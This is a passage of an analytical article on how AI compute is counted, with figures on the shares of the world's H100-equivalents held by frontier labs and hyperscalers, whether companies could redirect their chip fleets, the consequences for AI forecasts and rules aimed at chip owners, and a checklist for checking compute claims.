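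Counting chips by owner or by user avoids double counting, as long as the list doesn't mix the two. A complete list of owners and a complete list of users would give the same total, because every chip has one owner and, at any moment, one main user. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts chips in large clusters, avoids counting tenants in addition to the operators whose clusters they use.

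### The five largest labs' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If installation took one quarter, 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five labs' total is 38% of that. If installation took two quarters, 12 million were running, and the labs' share is 51%. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, which seems to hold only with the shorter delay.

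However, the 51% comes from using one installation delay for the labs and another for the world. If installation took two quarters everywhere, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running too. If 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running, the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges, DeepMind's compute falls to about 1.26 million H100e and that of Meta's lab to about 850,000.

A longer delay also lowers the estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI starts from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, and with a longer delay fewer of the chips in them would have been from Nvidia's newer, more efficient generation. That could reduce OpenAI's figure by about 17%. Anthropic's would fall a little as well, but the table leaves it unchanged:

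| H100e, end of 2025 | One quarter's delay | Two quarters' delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.45 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.26 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.85 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.62 million |
| Five labs | 6.13 million | 5.37 million |
| World, running | 16 million | 12 million |
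| Five labs' share | 38% | 45% |

The share stays below half with either delay. Adding the hardware Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, at most about 435,000 H100e, would raise the 45% to about 48%.

The estimates for the labs could also be wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the five labs' total was probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33–47% of 16 million. If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, an error of the same proportion could raise the share to about 55%. The labs' share is therefore very likely to be less than half with a one-quarter delay, and slightly more likely than not to be less than half with a two-quarter delay.

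Counting all the chips Google and Meta owned, instead of only their labs' share, raises the total for the five to 10.8 million H100e, or 54% of the 20 million sold. This would suggest that frontier developers used most of the world's AI compute, when a lot of it probably went to smaller developers of language models, to running models that anyone can download, and to ranking. AI for images, sound, biology and robotics also uses some.

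The world total is also easy to misread. Silicon Forward's *The Compute Oligopoly*, another unsigned page, describes 20 million H100e as "operational", but that is the number sold. Dividing the five labs' compute by that number gives 31%, well below either figure in the table. The page's main claim, that the labs used less than half of the total, still holds after the correction, but the labs had less room to expand than if all 20 million had been operational.

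The same slip sometimes does little harm. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* described the total from a database of chip sales as "global computing capacity". By Epoch AI's later count, chip makers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025. If chips start running about a quarter after they are sold, roughly that much was running when the article appeared, so its figure was about right for January even though it counted sales.

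### Could the owners redirect their fleets?

There is still a good case for counting the whole fleet. The same GPU can rank ads one month and train a language model the next, so a company could move its whole fleet to frontier AI without buying more chips. If Google had given DeepMind all of its running chips at the end of 2025, the lab would have had 3.42 million H100e, twice as much as OpenAI. Someone who wants to know what a company could do in a crisis or a race may care more about that total than about how the chips are divided now.

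Companies move computing power between uses, sometimes quickly. Microsoft moved some of its capacity to Azure within one quarter in late 2025. The Colossus 1 deal moved an entire data centre's capacity from one frontier lab to a rival.

An owner can also change the split without reassigning any existing chips, because the fleets grow so fast. Suppose a lab has half of its parent's fleet and the fleet triples in a year, as Meta's did in 2025. If the lab gets all the new chips, its share rises to 83%. If it gets none, its share falls to 17%. An estimate of a lab's share can therefore be badly out of date after a year.

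Contracts with customers are one limit on how much compute a company can redirect to its own research. On Microsoft's January 2026 call with investors, finance chief Amy Hood said that many of the GPUs the company was buying were "already contracted for most of their useful life", and that its largest customers had bought the entire useful life of theirs. Microsoft depreciates such equipment over six years, so a GPU it installed for OpenAI in 2025 may be unavailable to its own researchers until about 2031.

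Google has also committed much of its compute to outside customers, who were using about 1.11 million of its running H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. That left at most 2.31 million for DeepMind, and only if Search, ads, YouTube and the rest of Google had used none. This maximum is 1.3 times OpenAI's compute, rather than the 2.9 times implied by ownership.

A company can buy its way out of a contract or find the customer other hardware, but this is expensive. Google is paying SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour for extra capacity. Replacing 1.11 million H100e for its customers at that price would cost:

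1.11 million × $4.50 × 8,760 ≈ $44 billion a year

That is almost half of Google's total capital expenditure in 2025. Probably no one could supply that much at short notice, either.

Meta had no cloud customers at the end of 2025, so its main constraint was its advertising business rather than contracts of this kind. Renting the equivalent of the chips outside its lab, about 830,000 H100e, would have cost $9.7 billion a year at Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100e-hour. Meta's ads bring in more than $200 billion a year, so if moving all of those chips to the lab had cut ad revenue by more than 5%, renting the same amount of computing power would have been cheaper. Single improvements to Meta's ranking models have raised conversions by 3% or more, so taking away every accelerator would probably cut ad revenue by far more than 5%. At the price Google is paying SpaceX, the break-even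 loss of ad revenue would be about 16%.

Meta's ads business makes a complete transfer of the chips to frontier models implausible, but it allows a partial or temporary one. Meta would presumably start with the chips that add least to revenue, such as those running experiments on ads models. It could also pause some training of ads models for a few weeks and keep using the existing ones to choose ads.

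By late 2026, Meta could less easily afford a costly gamble. It reported third-quarter operating income of $13 billion, 37% less than a year earlier, on revenue of $64.6 billion. If expenses had stayed the same, losing 5% of that revenue would have cut operating income by $3.2 billion, or a quarter. Meta also pays for most of its new chips with ad revenue, so a lab that took over the ads hardware would reduce its own future supply of chips.

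Microsoft doesn't publish how much revenue Copilot earns per GPU, but its choices give a rough minimum. It was giving Copilot GPUs that Azure customers wanted to rent, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said on the January call that the company didn't want to "maximize just one business". Renting 100,000 H100e to Azure customers at $1.34 an hour would bring in about $1.2 billion a year, so Microsoft must have expected Copilot to be worth at least that much in the long run. Moving Copilot's chips to research would mean giving up a use that Microsoft had already chosen over renting them out.

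A company may also use surplus computing power outside its frontier lab. On Meta's October 2025 call, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company was building early in case superintelligence arrived soon. If it took longer, he said, "we'll use the extra compute to accelerate our core business". He expected that business to use a very large amount of it profitably. In the worst case, he said, Meta would slow its building for a while until its needs caught up with what it had built.

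These remarks partly support counting the fleet as frontier capacity, because Zuckerberg also said the larger investment was primarily for AI research and new products. The lab had priority for many of the new chips. But Zuckerberg was also telling investors what would happen if the lab didn't need them all, so anyone who counted every chip as frontier capacity in advance would be assuming that it did.

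Meta could also rent out its spare chips. In July 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was building a cloud business to do this. If Meta signs long contracts with outside customers, it will find it as hard as Microsoft and Google do to get chips back for its own lab.

A company's fleet is therefore an upper limit on the compute its lab could have, and is usually far more than the lab has. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, the lab's present compute is a better guide. Over a year or more, the company's choices about new chips matter most, and a forecast should allow for a wide range in the lab's share of the fleet.

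### How long frontier labs can outgrow the industry

Labs can also get more compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two labs start with 20% and keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world's stock keeps tripling. Their share then grows by a third each year:

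share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

| Years | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% after 5.6 years. The labs can't really get that far, since other users will always need some chips. Much of the supply is also under long contracts, as Epoch AI points out, so taking it over may be slow and expensive.

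How fast OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute grows depends on the small difference between two large growth rates, theirs and the world's. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. In 2024 and 2025, a threefold increase in power gave OpenAI about four times the compute. At the same ratio, 2.5-fold growth in power would give about 3.3-fold growth in compute. If Anthropic's compute grew at that rate too and the world's stock still tripled each year, their share would take more than six years to double.

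Treating fleets as frontier capacity makes the room for growth look much smaller. This is how long it would take each group to reach 100% if it quadrupled its compute every year while the world's stock tripled:

| Group | Starting share | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 5.6 |
| Five largest labs | 38% | 3.3 |
| The same five, with Google's and Meta's whole fleets | 54% | 2.1 |

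An analyst who made the mistake in the last row would expect the labs' growth to slow more than a year too early.

### Forecasts of AI progress

As long as the labs can keep increasing their share of the world's chips, their compute will grow faster than the chip supply. If the supply triples each year and a lab's compute quadruples, then over two years the supply grows ninefold and the lab's compute sixteenfold. A forecaster who used the supply's growth rate to model AI progress would have missed almost half of the compute OpenAI gained in 2024 and 2025.

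The opposite error becomes more likely later. Once the labs use most of the available chips, they can't keep quadrupling their compute unless the whole industry does the same. Epoch AI calculated that AI capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Bogaart and colleagues projected in June 2026 that the hyperscalers would spend over $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from there would take spending to $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of gross world product, so spending on that scale would need AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

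Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop progress. Suppose the world's stock reaches 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, spending then stays flat, and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, roughly the historical rate. The stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, and labs would keep training new models with the chips they already had. But a forecast that extended the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025 into 2027 and 2028 would be far too high.

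### Rules aimed at chip owners

Owning chips is a poor test of who develops frontier models. A regulator might still prefer to deal with chip owners, because there are few of them. Reporting rules for five hyperscalers would have covered 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

If a rule for frontier developers had applied to any company owning more than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, it would have covered Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If it had applied instead to labs using more than 1 million, it would have covered OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta's lab is 996,000, so whether the rule covered that lab could have depended on how Meta classified its chips.

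Owners can still help a regulator, since they know who rents from them. A rule could require cloud companies to report their largest customers and how much compute each one uses. The rule would have to cover every company that rents the chips out again, because CoreWeave's records might show only that Microsoft was the customer.

The labs' room for growth also affects how soon limits on chip supply would constrain them. If the world's running stock had stopped growing at 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have kept quadrupling their compute for about 15 months by taking over other users' chips. If all five labs had tried this, they would have run out of chips to take over after about eight months. Contracts would have slowed them, but a limit on new chips would still have hurt smaller developers and other users before it stopped the largest labs.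 Once the labs use most of the stock, the same limit would affect them almost immediately.

### Checking a claim about frontier compute

These questions catch most of the errors:

- Does the figure cover the chips a company owns or the chips its lab uses? Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, tracks "ownership, not usage".
- Were the chips running, and on what date? If the figure comes from sales, subtract the chips still waiting for installation. If it comes from working data centres, don't subtract them again.
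- Which work counts as frontier work? For Google at the end of 2025, the central estimate is 46% with the serving of DeepMind's models and 23% without it.
- Does every rented chip appear only once, under its owner or under its user?
- Do both parts of a percentage use the same unit, date and installation delay?
- Did the company publish the number, or did someone estimate it? An estimate needs a range and a method that others can check.
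- If the claim is about what a company could do, how soon could it move the chips, and which contracts or revenue would it have to give up?
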